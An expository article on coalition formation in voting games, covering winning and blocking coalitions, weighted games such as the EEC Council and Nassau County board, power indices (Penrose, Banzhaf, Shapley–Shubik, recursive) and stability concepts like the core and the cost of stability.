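# Coalition formation in voting games: winning coalitions, abstention and veto

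## Winning, losing and blocking coalitions: the model of 1944 to 1962

A voting game is a mathematical model of a decision that a group can take only if enough of its members act together. The members may be people on a committee, parties in a parliament, shareholders of a company or governments on an international council. The model specifies only which combinations of members can decide. Voting games belong to cooperative game theory, in which players can make binding agreements. Researchers use voting games to study which alliances form, what an alliance loses when a member leaves, and how a right of veto or the option to abstain changes the result.

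In a committee of three, player 1 has three votes, players 2 and 3 have two each, and a proposal needs five of the seven votes to pass. Player 1 cannot pass it alone but can with either colleague. Players 2 and 3 cannot pass it together, even though their four votes are a majority. Lowering the threshold to four leaves everyone's votes unchanged but adds players 2 and 3 to the list of groups that can win. Any two members are then enough, and player 1's extra vote gives no advantage.

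### Why agreements must bind

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, founded the subject with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their first game for more than two players, the simple majority game of three persons, shows why agreements matter. Each player privately names one of the other two. If two players name each other, each of them receives half a unit and the third pays one unit; otherwise nobody pays anything. A player who chooses alone has no reason to name one of the others rather than the other, since their positions are identical, but two players who agree beforehand to name each other are sure to receive half a unit each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore held that "understandings" outside the rules are necessary in this game. Neither partner can be free to drop the agreement at the last moment, because the third player, who stands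 to lose a whole unit, has good reason to offer one of them a little extra to switch.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, state the assumption that removes this difficulty. Before play begins, any set of players can negotiate a binding pact to coordinate their strategies and redistribute what they receive. A coalition has "formed" when its members have made such a pact. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called the 1944 theory "cooperative" because it rests on the coalitions that players can form. His own theory instead assumes that each participant acts independently.

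A coalition with a binding pact behaves like a single player. Its members carry out one joint plan and share one total, and the worst the outsiders can do is unite in the same way. A game among many players therefore reduces to a contest between two sides, the coalition S and everybody else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern already had a theory of two-player contests, which gives the amount each side can guarantee itself. They wrote this amount as v(S) and called the function v, which assigns an amount to every coalition, the characteristic function. In the naming game, a lone player who faces two united opponents loses one unit, so v is −1 for each player alone. Any pair can guarantee itself 1. All three together get 0, because there is no one outside the coalition to win from.

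Felsenthal and Machover avoid the word "coalition" because game theorists apply it to any set of voters, including opponents who happen to vote the same way on one bill, whereas in politics it means an alliance that has agreed to act together. The political meaning suits the theory of binding pacts, where a coalition is a set of players who act together under a binding agreement. A list of winning coalitions is then a list of the agreements that would succeed if the players made them. The theory assumes that these agreements are binding, but Felsenthal and Machover also point out that a pact has no force under a secret ballot, because nobody can check that the members voted as they agreed.

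### Simple games

In many decisions v(S) can take only two values. An alliance of parties gets its law if it has a majority and nothing if it is even one vote short. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called such games simple and devoted the tenth chapter of their book to them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley then systematised the subject. His *Simple Games* (1954), a memorandum for the research organisation RAND, contains a table of every simple game with up to four players. His article *Simple games* (1962) starts from the observation that coalitions in parliamentary bodies are either all-powerful or ineffectual.

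Let N be the set of all players. A simple game gives every coalition S a value v(S) of 1 or 0, under three conditions:

- v(∅) = 0, so the empty coalition loses.
- v(N) = 1, so all the players together win.
- If T contains S, then v(S) ≤ v(T), so extra members never turn a win into a loss.

A coalition with value 1 is winning and a coalition with value 0 is losing. Felsenthal and Machover restate the conditions in terms of votes. A unanimous yes passes the bill, a unanimous no defeats it, and changing a vote from no to yes never defeats a bill that would otherwise have passed.

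Shapley's games are more general than those of 1944. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated simple games within the theory of zero-sum and constant-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so if a coalition loses, its opponents win. Shapley's conditions allow both sides to lose, as when neither the government nor the opposition in a parliament has the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution.

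Because of the third condition, we can describe the whole game by listing only its minimal winning coalitions, which are winning coalitions that lose if any one member leaves. Every other winning coalition is one of these with extra members added.

### Weighted voting games and three examples

Most familiar voting rules are weighted voting games, in which each player has a non-negative weight and a coalition wins when its members' weights add up to at least a quota q. The standard notation is [q; w1, ..., wn]. The committee described at the start is [5; 3,2,2] with the higher threshold and [4; 3,2,2] with the lower one. If a fourth member with one vote joins and the quota stays at five, the game becomes [5; 3,2,2,1].

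| Game | Winning coalitions, with total weight | Minimal winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Veto game [5; 3,2,2] | {1,2}: 5; {1,3}: 5; {1,2,3}: 7 | {1,2}, {1,3} |
| Any-two game [4; 3,2,2] | {1,2}: 5; {1,3}: 5; {2,3}: 4; {1,2,3}: 7 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
| Four-player game [5; 3,2,2,1] | {1,2}: 5; {1,3}: 5; {1,2,3}: 7; {1,2,4}: 6; {1,3,4}: 6; {2,3,4}: 5; {1,2,3,4}: 8 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3,4} |

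*Principal Component Analysis and Power Indices* (Molinero, Monsó and Samaniego, 2026) uses the same four-player game without weights. It lists the three minimal winning coalitions, which determine all seven winning coalitions.

A veto player belongs to every winning coalition. Player 1 is a veto player in the veto game because both minimal winning coalitions contain player 1. The four-player game adds one small member and leaves player 1's weight and the quota unchanged. Player 1 loses the veto there because players 2, 3 and 4 can reach the quota of five without player 1.

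In the any-two game, player 1 has 1.5 times as many votes as either colleague, but the extra votes give no advantage. Swapping players 1 and 3 in the list of winning coalitions leaves the list unchanged. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) gives a starker example, a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Each member needs exactly one ally, so the three are in identical positions. The weights [50; 49,48,2] and [2; 1,1,1] both describe this council and the any-two game.

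A player with positive weight can be a null player, one whose joining or leaving never changes the result of any coalition. Luxembourg was a null player in the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. As Kurz (2012) shows in *On the Inverse Power Index Problem*, the other five members all had even weights, so their votes for a proposal always added up to an even number. If that total was 12 or more, the proposal passed without Luxembourg, and if it was 10 or less, Luxembourg's single vote could not bring it to 12.

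With a quota of 11, the minimal winning coalitions would have been the three large states, or two large states together with any two of the three small ones. Luxembourg, with one vote, would therefore have been interchangeable with Belgium, which had two. The member with one vote is also useful in the four-player game, because players 2 and 3 need exactly one more vote to win without player 1.

A member's influence also depends on who else is in the coalition. A member is critical if their departure turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Player 4 is critical in {2,3,4}, since players 2 and 3 alone have only four votes, but not in {1,2,4}, since players 1 and 2 have five and still win. Player 2 is critical in {1,2,4} but not in {1,2,3}, where players 1 and 3 can win without player 2. In the coalition of all four, nobody is critical because any three members still win. A single measure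 of a member's influence therefore has to average over many coalitions, and power indices are different ways of taking that average.

### Blocking and deadlock

A blocking coalition is a losing coalition whose outsiders also lose, even if all of them unite. It cannot pass a motion itself, but it can stop the others from passing one. In the veto game, player 1 blocks alone, and players 2 and 3 block together. In the four-player game, {1,4} and {2,3} have four votes each, and each blocks the other. The any-two game has no blocking coalition, because a losing coalition has at most one member, which leaves at least two players outside, who win.

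A game is proper if the players outside any winning coalition lose, and strong if the players outside any losing coalition win. All three example games are proper, since two disjoint coalitions cannot both reach a quota above half the total weight. Only the any-two game is strong. Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 8* uses an example with the minimal winning coalitions {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4}. It differs from the four-player game only in that {1,4} wins, which removes the deadlock and makes the game strong.

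In a proper game, any two winning coalitions share at least one member. If two winning coalitions S and T had no member in common, all of T would be outside S. The players outside S would then contain a winning coalition and so would also win, which contradicts properness.

Whether a rule ought to be proper depends on what a win brings. If the winners divide a prize of 1, two separate winning coalitions would take 2 in total, which is more than there is. For this reason, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) say in *Voting Power Measurement* that improper games make no sense in cooperative game theory except as parts of larger games that are proper. But in a vote between one alternative and the status quo, as *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) explains, two winning coalitions cannot contradict each other, because the alternative passes if all the members of some winning coalition vote for it.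 Improper rules exist in practice, and Napel mentions parliaments in which a minority can set up a committee of inquiry.

With three players it is possible to write down every rule. Apart from a change of names there are eight simple games, and five of them are proper:

- One player decides alone.
- Two particular players must agree, and the third is null.
- All three must agree.
- One particular player needs either of the others, as in the veto game.
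- Any two players suffice.

In the first of the three improper games, any player can win alone. In the second, either of two particular players can win alone. In the third, one player can win alone, and so can the other two together. Kurz counts a rule again when different players fill the same roles, so his total is 18. His count rises to 166 with four players and 7,579 with five.

The first of these rules has a dictator, a player who wins alone. In a proper game a dictator is also a veto player, since the other players together must lose. A veto player need not be a dictator. Suppose that player i has a veto. The other players together lose because their coalition lacks i. If the game is strong, i alone must then win, which makes i a dictator. So if a veto player is not a dictator, the rule allows deadlock, because neither that player alone nor all the others together can pass anything.

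### Rules that no set of weights can express

A voting rule that does not mention weights can sometimes be written as a weighted game. A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes in favour out of 15 and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. Napel notes that, if one ignores abstention, this is the weighted game with quota 39 in which each permanent member has weight 7 and each of the other ten has weight 1. The five permanent members and any four others have a combined weight of exactly 39. If one permanent member is missing, the other 14 members have a combined weight of only 38.

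A legislature with two chambers usually can't be represented by weights and a quota. Suppose one chamber consists of a, b and c, the other consists of x, y and z, and a bill needs two votes in each. If some weights and a quota q reproduced this rule, the winning coalitions {a,b,x,y} and {a,c,x,z} would each weigh at least q, so together they would weigh at least 2q. Swapping b and z between them gives {a,x,y,z}, which has only one vote in the first chamber, and {a,b,c,x}, which has only one in the second. Both of these lose, so together they would weigh less than 2q. But the swap doesn't change the combined weight, so no such weights and quota exist.

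Napel calls this kind of exchange a trade. According to a 1999 theorem by Alan Taylor and William Zwicker, which Napel cites, a simple game is weighted if and only if no trade among any number of winning coalitions can turn them all into losing ones.

The reason is that weights put all the players in one order, so a heavier player can replace a lighter one in any winning coalition and the coalition still wins. In the two-chamber legislature, b cannot replace z in {a,c,x,z}, and z cannot replace b in {a,b,x,y}, so neither can count as the heavier. Such an order does not guarantee that a game has weights. Kurz compares weighted games with all the games in which, for any two players, one can always replace the other. With up to five players, the two classes are the same. With six players, 1,111 of the 1,171 such games are weighted, and with nine players, about one in 287 is.

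These exceptions include some of the most important rules in use. Napel lists the qualified majority rule of the Council of the EU, the rule for amending the Canadian constitution and the federal legislative system of the United States. The American system is still a simple game. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) applied the theory to Congress, and *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (2017) treats representatives, senators, the vice president and the president as players in one game. With every seat filled and everyone voting, a coalition wins if it contains the president, 218 representatives and either 51 senators or 50 senators and the vice president. It also wins without the president if it contains 290 representatives and 67 senators, the two-thirds majorities needed to override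 a presidential veto. Because such coalitions can win without the president, the president is not a veto player in the theory's sense, despite having a constitutional veto.

### What the model leaves out

A simple game does not include the players' preferences. In the any-two game, the three pairs are equally able to win, even if players 1 and 3 have opposed each other on every issue for twenty years. This can be an advantage when designing a constitution, since nobody knows what future members will want, but it is a serious gap when predicting a particular vote. Napel concedes that the formal distribution of power may help little with such predictions.

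The nature of the prize is also disputed. Shapley wrote in 1962 that in voting games "the acquisition of power is the payoff", which the winners can divide among themselves. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971, in a passage that Felsenthal and Machover quote, that a collective body is usually deciding whether to take some action, and that the action has its own consequences for everyone, which the winners cannot divide as they please. Coleman's description fits most legislation better, while Shapley's fits the distribution of cabinet posts. Coleman himself allowed an exception for party conventions, where the winning candidate's supporters can expect spoils.

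The list of winning coalitions also omits the order of moves. In the veto game, the list is the same whether player 1 makes the first offer or waits for the others to bid. It does not show who may make a proposal or what happens after a refusal.

Finally, every vote is a yes or a no, because each player either joins the coalition in favour or stays outside it. The weights for the Security Council depend on this simplification. Felsenthal and Machover object that Shapley misdescribed the Council by treating it as a simple game, because a permanent member's abstention differs from both a yes and a no. It does not count towards the nine votes a resolution needs, but it does not veto the resolution either.

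## How much one member's joining or leaving matters: pivots and swings, 1946 onward

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, published the first power index in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published a different one in 1954. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, independently had the same idea as Penrose in 1965, and Coleman added three related measures in 1971. They all used different methods to count how often one member's choice decides whether a coalition wins.

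### Votes without influence in Nassau County

Banzhaf's interest was legal. In the early 1960s the US Supreme Court ruled that one person's vote should be worth as much as another's, as far as possible. One way to comply was to keep districts of unequal size and give their representatives unequal numbers of votes. Felsenthal and Machover report that Banzhaf wrote *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965) to criticise this remedy. The article examined the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York.

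In 1964 the board had 115 votes, and a motion needed 58. The two supervisors from Hempstead had 31 votes each, Oyster Bay's had 28, North Hempstead's had 21, and those from Long Beach and Glen Cove had two each. Any two of the three largest members had at least 59 votes and could pass a motion. Only one of them, even with all three smaller members, had at most 56 votes and could not. The board therefore decided as if only three supervisors sat on it, with one vote each. North Hempstead's supervisor held 18% of the votes and was a null player, as Luxembourg was in the early European Council.

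New York's highest court soon adopted Banzhaf's test. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the judges measured a legislator's voting power by his ability to affect the result by voting, rather than by the number of votes he casts. They gave the example of a legislator who represents 60% of the population and casts 60% of the votes, which gives him all the power under simple majority rule. Counties that wanted weighted voting now had to submit computer analyses, though the judges worried that such cases would drag the courts into a "mathematical quagmire".

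Nassau County wrote the test into its law in 1972 and guaranteed that no town or city would be wholly without power. The figures for its 1982 allocation appear in *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board* (1984), a ruling by the United States Court of Appeals, Second Circuit. The six supervisors had 30, 28, 22, 15, 7 and 6 votes, and a motion needed 65 of the 108. Long Beach, with seven votes, had 5.77% of the voting power, while Glen Cove, with six, had 1.92%. Glen Cove's votes decide the outcome only if the other supporters have between 59 and 64 votes, and only one combination of supervisors has a total in that range. Long Beach is critical in three coalitions, so with one more vote it has three times Glen Cove's power.

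Hempstead had 56% of the population and 58 votes, a majority, but its two supervisors could not pass a motion by themselves. Under an ordinary majority quota of 55, they could have passed anything they agreed on, and the other four members would have had no influence over it. The county avoided this by raising the quota, which meant that the majority of the population no longer had a majority on the board. Residents kept suing, and in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York heard eight voters who relied on a 1989 Supreme Court opinion that had called Banzhaf's method "an unrealistic approach".

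### Counting swings

Penrose asked how likely one voter's choice is to settle the result if all the others toss coins to decide between yes and no. With n players, the other n − 1 can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ equally likely ways. Let h be a player's number of swings, meaning the winning coalitions in which that player is critical, and let W be the total number of winning coalitions.

- Penrose measure: h / 2ⁿ⁻¹
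- Banzhaf index: h divided by the total number of swings of all players
- Coleman's power of the body to act: W / 2ⁿ
- Coleman's power of a member to prevent action: h / W
- Coleman's power of a member to initiate action: h / (2ⁿ − W)

In the veto game [5; 3,2,2], the winning coalitions are {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}. Player 1 is critical in all three, player 2 only in {1,2}, and player 3 only in {1,3}. For each player, the other two can vote in four ways, so the Penrose measures are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. There are five swings in all, so the Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

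Coleman's first quantity, the power to act, describes the committee as a whole. It is 3/8 here because three of the eight possible coalitions win. His other two quantities measure a member's power to block a proposal and to get one passed. Player 1's departure defeats every winning coalition, so player 1's power to prevent action is 1, as it is for any veto player. Players 2 and 3 can each defeat one of the three winning coalitions by leaving, so each has a power to prevent action of 1/3. Player 1 can turn three of the five losing coalitions, {2}, {3} and {2,3}, into winning ones by joining, which gives a power to initiate action of 3/5. For players 2 and 3 it is 1/5 each. The powers to initiate equal the Banzhaf shares only because this game has five losing coalitions and five swings.

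The Penrose measure is the harmonic mean of the two Coleman powers. Their reciprocals add up to W/h + (2ⁿ − W)/h = 2ⁿ/h, and dividing 2 by this sum gives h / 2ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging hides the imbalance in a veto player's power. Player 1, whose Penrose measure is 3/4, can block any proposal but has much less power to get one passed.

Rescaling the swings so that they add up to one also loses information. Suppose the committee raises its quota from five to seven, so that all three must agree. Each player is then critical in one coalition, and the Banzhaf share of player 2 rises from 1/5 to 1/3. But player 2's Penrose measure is 1/4 under both quotas, so player 2 decides the result no more often than before. Its share is larger only because player 1 now decides the result less often. The committee's power to act falls from 3/8 to 1/8.

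### Counting pivots

Shapley and Shubik lined the players up. The players join a coalition one after another in support of a motion, and the pivot is the one who first makes the coalition winning. A player's index is the share of all n! orderings in which that player is the pivot. In the veto game there are six:

| Order of joining | Pivot |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
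| 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

The shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. We can also get them without listing the orderings. If a player is critical in a coalition of s members, the other s − 1 members can arrive before that player in (s − 1)! orders, and the outsiders can arrive afterwards in (n − s)! orders. A player's Shapley–Shubik index is therefore the sum of (s − 1)!(n − s)! / n! over the coalitions in which that player is critical.

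Both indices count the same swings, but the Banzhaf index weights them all equally, while the Shapley–Shubik index weights each one by the size of the coalition. With three players, a swing in a pair counts for 1/6 and a swing in the coalition of all three for 1/3. Only player 1, the veto player, is critical in the full coalition, so only player 1 gets the double weight. In the four-player game [5; 3,2,2,1], swings in pairs and in trios both count for 1/12, and nobody is critical in the coalition of all four. The two indices are therefore the same, at 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12.

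Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) recount in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* that the Shapley–Shubik index is also the probability of being critical when voters judge proposals by a shared standard. Every voter says yes with the same probability p, and p varies evenly between 0 and 1 from one proposal to the next. In the veto game, player 1 is critical unless players 2 and 3 both vote no, so its probability of being critical is 1 − (1 − p)². At p = 1/2 this is 3/4, the Penrose measure, and its average over all values of p is 2/3. Player 2 is critical when player 1 votes yes and player 3 votes no, which has probability p(1 − p). This is 1/4 at p = 1/2 and 1/6 on average. A shared standard makes near-unanimous votes more common, and in those player 1 is often critical while the others are not.

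The choice between the indices also depends on what a win brings, the point on which Shapley and Coleman disagreed. Felsenthal and Machover argued in their 1998 book *The Measurement of Voting Power* that either index can be appropriate, depending on the body. The Shapley–Shubik index suits votes in which the winners divide a prize, because every ordering has exactly one pivot and so the shares add up to the whole. Penrose measures have no fixed total, but they don't need one when members are influencing a decision rather than dividing a prize.

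### Should an index ignore preferences?

Neither way of counting uses information about what the members want. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis criticized this in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999). They argued that governments with similar policy positions are far more likely to vote together than those at opposite extremes, so an index that treats all these coalitions as equally likely is a poor guide to who influences legislation.

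Suppose the players in the any-two game [4; 3,2,2] are left, centre and right, and that left and right will never form a coalition without the centre. The remaining winning coalitions are left with centre, centre with right, and all three, the same as in the veto game with the centre as the veto player. The centre's Shapley–Shubik share doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, although the voting rules are the same.

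Defenders reply that a constitution must be judged before anyone knows the voters' preferences. In *Influence in Weighted Committees*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019) describe a hiring committee in which groups of six, five and three members have different favourites. The six-member group's favourite wins under plurality voting, the five-member group's wins a runoff between the top two, and the three-member group's beats every rival in pairwise votes. Once the groups know their preferences, each will recommend the method that suits it, so a comparison of methods for general use has to average over the preferences that might arise.

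Machover, in *Response to Braham and Steffen*, defends the coin toss itself by pointing out that yes and no are mirror images, like a proposition and its negation, so without information about the proposals there is no reason to favour either. This justifies the Penrose measure only as a description of a rule and does not show that real voters behave independently.

The assumption that people vote independently, as if by coin toss, can still lead a constitution's designers astray. They may not know future voters' preferences, but they know that people's votes are correlated. In a large electorate of n people who decide by majority, the Penrose measure of one voter is about √(2/(πn)), or roughly one in 1,250 for a million voters. Quadrupling the electorate only halves it. Penrose concluded that countries in an international assembly should have voting weight in proportion to the square root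 of their population. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, compared the coin-toss model with election results in the United States and Europe. They found that the chance of a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/n, because large elections are close much less often than the model predicts. On that evidence, weights in proportion to population are about fair.

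### Weighting coalitions by their cohesion

Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, still count swings but drop the assumption that all coalitions are equally plausible. They give each coalition S a cohesion κ(S), which is higher the more easily its members can work together. In their version of the Banzhaf index, each coalition S containing a given player has probability κ(S)ᵇ divided by the sum of κ(T)ᵇ over all coalitions T containing that player. The player's power is the total probability of the coalitions in which that player is critical, rescaled so that all players' shares sum to one. The exponent b sets how strongly cohesion counts, and setting b = 0 gives the ordinary index. The Shapley–Shubik version also multiplies each term by the usual weight for the coalition's size.

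Their clearest example is the West German parliament elected in 1980, where any two of the three parties had a majority. In 1982 the small liberal party, the FDP, left its coalition with the Social Democrats (SPD) and put the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) in power. Pitz and Ferraz set a coalition's cohesion at 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between its two most distant members on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. They place the SPD at 3, the CDU/CSU at 7, and the FDP at 5.5 before its change of course and 6.5 after it. With b = 1, the results are:

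| Party | Seats | Shapley–Shubik index | With cohesion, before | With cohesion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 226 | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.387 |
| SPD | 218 | 0.333 | 0.285 | 0.218 |
| FDP | 53 | 0.333 | 0.376 | 0.394 |

The SPD loses almost a quarter of its power without losing a seat. This account of 1982 is plausible, but it is not a prediction, because Pitz and Ferraz already knew about the realignment when they chose the FDP's later position to reflect it. They acknowledge that the model takes cohesion as given, whereas in politics it results from the parties' own strategies.

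Cohesion can also be zero. In the German parliament elected in February 2025, the far-right AfD has 152 seats and the SPD 120, and the ordinary Shapley–Shubik index gives each 0.233. If every other party refuses to form a coalition with the AfD, the AfD's power falls to zero. The CDU/CSU then belongs to every winning coalition that can form, and its index rises from 0.400 to 0.545 at b = 1.

The results depend heavily on which parties are counted as one player. In analyzing the French election of 2024, Pitz and Ferraz first treat the left-wing alliance NFP as a single bloc and exclude both it and the far-right RN from all coalitions. The remaining groups have 243 seats, 46 short of a majority, so no group has any power. If they instead split the alliance and, of its members, exclude only the radical party LFI, the other groups have 367 seats and can govern.

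A proof checker has verified their theorem that certain axioms lead to this family of indices. But the axioms already include the assumption that probability depends on a power of cohesion, so the theorem does not show that real coalitions form this way.

### Partial credit, and members who can block

Suppose three people vote under majority rule and all say yes. Nobody is critical, since any one of them could have voted no without changing the result, so nobody gets credit for this vote under the older measures. Abizadeh and Vetta object that the proposal passed because these people voted for it, and that each of them contributed something.

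Their recursive measure assigns a score to each voter for each possible combination of votes:

- A voter whose own change of vote would reverse the result scores 1.
- A voter on the losing side scores 0.
- Any other voter on the winning side receives an average. Take each way in which one member of the winning side could switch without changing the result, find the voter's score there, and average these scores.

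In the unanimous vote, one person's switch would leave a majority of two to one. Each voter belongs to that majority after two of the three possible switches and is critical both times, so each scores 2/3. The recursive measure is a voter's average score over all 2ⁿ combinations of votes. In the veto game, player 1 scores 1 in six of the eight combinations, 0 when it alone votes yes, and 2/3 when everybody votes no, so its average is 5/6. Players 2 and 3 each get 17/48, or about 0.35, compared with 1/4 on the Penrose measure.

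One can choose among measures by checking them against cases where we have firm expectations. Abizadeh and Vetta's *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) proposes five such tests for veto players, each with a counterpart for a player who can pass a motion alone.

Two of the tests concern members who merge into a bloc. When a veto player votes no, the motion fails whatever the other bloc members would have done, so they can add to the veto player's power only when it votes yes. They also give up the freedom to vote separately. Abizadeh and Vetta therefore expect a bloc with a veto player to have no more power than its members had in total before merging. In the weak form of the test, every bloc member has a veto, and in the strong form at least one does.

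The Penrose measure fails even the weak form. If three players must all agree, each has 1/4, for a total of 3/4, but a bloc of all three decides alone and has 1. The Shapley–Shubik index passes the weak form. In any ordering where the pivot is outside the bloc, all the veto players have already joined, so merging them doesn't change the pivot. The index fails the strong form in the veto game, where players 1 and 2 have 2/3 and 1/6 separately, for a total of 5/6, but together decide everything and have 1. The recursive measure passes both forms.

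Two more tests set a minimum for a veto player's power. The members of a winning coalition S can jointly do whatever a dictator could, and a veto player among them should be at least as powerful as the average member. A veto player should therefore have at least a dictator's power divided by the number of members of S. The weaker test applies only when everyone in S has a veto. The Penrose measure fails again, because under unanimity it gives each of n players only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is less than the required 1/n when n is at least three.

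The Shapley–Shubik index passes both forms. When the veto player is the last member of S to join, the coalition changes from losing to winning, so the veto player is the pivot. This happens in 1/|S| of all orderings, where |S| is the number of members of S. The recursive measure passes for a similar reason, since its averages for losing coalitions amount to letting the opponents switch to yes one at a time in random order.

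The last test adds a new veto player to an existing game and leaves everything else unchanged, which should not make any existing player gain relative to another. Adding one to the veto game halves the Penrose measures of players 1 and 2, from 3/4 and 1/4 to 3/8 and 1/8, because each can now be critical only if the newcomer votes yes, which has probability 1/2. The ratio between them stays at 3:1. Their Shapley–Shubik shares change from 2/3 and 1/6 to 5/12 and 1/12, so that ratio rises from 4:1 to 5:1. The ratio rises because, under a shared standard, the newcomer tends to vote yes when everyone else does, and in those votes player 1 is still critical but player 2 usually isn't.

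| Test | Penrose measure | Shapley–Shubik index | Recursive measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc of veto players only | fails | passes | passes |
| Bloc with at least one veto player | fails | fails | passes |
| Minimum power, all of S have a veto | fails | passes | passes |
| Minimum power, any veto player in S | fails | passes | passes |
| Added veto player | passes | fails | passes |

The recursive measure's perfect score is less impressive because its designers, Abizadeh and Vetta, also drew up the tests. The last test revises one by Felsenthal and Machover, who compared the players' total power before and after the addition. Abizadeh and Vetta compare only the part of that power that comes from voting yes. The recursive measure fails the original test in this same example, where player 1's total power rises from about 2.35 times player 2's to about 2.58 times. Abizadeh and Vetta defend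 the revision by arguing that a new veto reduces the value of yes votes in particular, so players whose power rests more on partial credit for yes votes can lose more than others. They see no reason why a measure should obscure that difference.

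## Why coalitions are unstable unless someone has a veto, 1953 onward

Power indices average over all the coalitions that could form, but they do not predict which one will form or whether its members can agree on terms that nobody has reason to reopen. To study these questions, suppose that there are three players, any two of whom can win, as in the any-two game [4; 3,2,2], and that the winners may divide a prize of one unit as they like.

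If the players plan to take a third each, players 1 and 2 can drop player 3 and take half each. Player 3, who would now get nothing, can offer player 2 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4. Player 1 can then offer player 3 half and keep the other half. Binding agreements do not prevent this, because the players make these offers before anyone has committed.

No division of the unit among the three players is stable. At least one player always receives something, so the other two together receive less than the whole unit. Those two can form a winning coalition, take the whole unit and split the gain, which leaves both better off.

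Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley gave this idea of stability its modern form, the core, in the early 1950s. The core is the set of divisions that give the members of every coalition, in total, at least what they could secure together without anyone else. In a simple game a losing coalition can secure nothing, so the condition matters only for winning coalitions, whose members must together receive the whole unit. No division satisfies this condition in the any-two game, so its core is empty.

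### Stable sets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had met the same problem in 1944, because the core is empty in every zero-sum game in which players gain by forming coalitions. Their solution, the stable set, was a set of divisions rather than a single one. One division dominates another if some coalition can enforce it and every member of that coalition gets more from it. In a stable set, no division dominates another, and every division outside the set is dominated by one inside.

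In the any-two game, the divisions (½,½,0), (½,0,½) and (0,½,½) form a stable set. Moving from one of them to another benefits only one player, who cannot win alone. In any other division, at least two players receive less than a half, and those two can move to the one that gives each of them a half.

Players can still overturn (½,½,0). For example, players 1 and 3 both prefer (0.6,0,0.4). But players 2 and 3 can then move to (0,½,½), which leaves player 1 with nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as a standard of behaviour, a custom that persists because departures from it do not last.

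Unfortunately, a game can have many stable sets. In the any-two game, fix player 3's share at any amount c below a half and let players 1 and 2 divide the rest in every possible way. All these divisions together also form a stable set:

- Inside the set, whatever player 1 gains player 2 loses, so no two players gain together.
- If a division outside the set gives player 3 more than c, players 1 and 2 have less than 1 − c between them and can both gain by returning to the set.
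- If it gives player 3 less than c, then player 1 or player 2 has less than 1 − c, since otherwise the total would exceed one. That player can take 1 − c and give c to player 3.

Each value of c gives a different stable set, and any of the three players can receive the fixed share. The theory does not determine which custom a group will adopt.

### Only veto players keep anything

In a simple game with a prize of one unit, the core is non-empty only if there is a veto player. If there is one, the core consists of all the divisions that give the whole prize to the veto players.

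To prove this, suppose player i has no veto. Some coalition wins without i, so all the other players together also win. In the core they must receive the whole unit, which leaves i with nothing. If nobody has a veto, everyone receives nothing, which is impossible because the shares add up to one. Now suppose there are veto players, and they divide the unit among themselves in any proportions. Every winning coalition contains all of them, so its members already receive the whole unit.

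Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, call this result folklore, meaning that specialists know it without crediting anyone in particular.

In the veto game [5; 3,2,2], the core contains only (1,0,0). Suppose player 1 offers player 2 a share of 0.4. Player 3, who would get nothing, offers to join for 0.3. Player 2 then asks for only 0.2, and the undercutting continues until player 1 has everything. Players 2 and 3 could prevent this by first making a binding agreement with each other, since player 1 cannot win without one of them.

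This prediction is much more extreme than the shares of 2/3 or 3/5 that the power indices assign to player 1. It also differs from the prediction of stable set theory, in which players 1 and 2 may divide the prize in any way. In models from 1989 onward that specify who makes offers and when, a veto player often gets less than the whole prize.

Under unanimity every player has a veto, so every division is in the core, and the players may still argue indefinitely about which one to choose.

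The theorem also assumes there is only one prize. Bachrach and colleagues consider players who can split into teams, each earning its own reward. If any two of four players can complete a task worth one unit, two pairs can form and each player can take half a unit. No pair could earn more by regrouping, so the arrangement is stable even though nobody has a veto.

### What it would cost to buy stability

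An outsider may want all the players to stay together even though the core is empty. A party leader, for example, might offer three rival factions extra funds on condition that none of them breaks away. Bachrach and colleagues define the cost of stability as the smallest such payment that makes the core non-empty.

In the any-two game, let the players receive p₁, p₂ and p₃, including the outside payment. No pair will leave if

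- p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1
- p₁ + p₃ ≥ 1
- p₂ + p₃ ≥ 1

Adding these conditions gives 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) ≥ 3, so the players need at least 1.5 units in total. Half a unit each is enough. The prize supplies one unit, so the cost of stability is ½.

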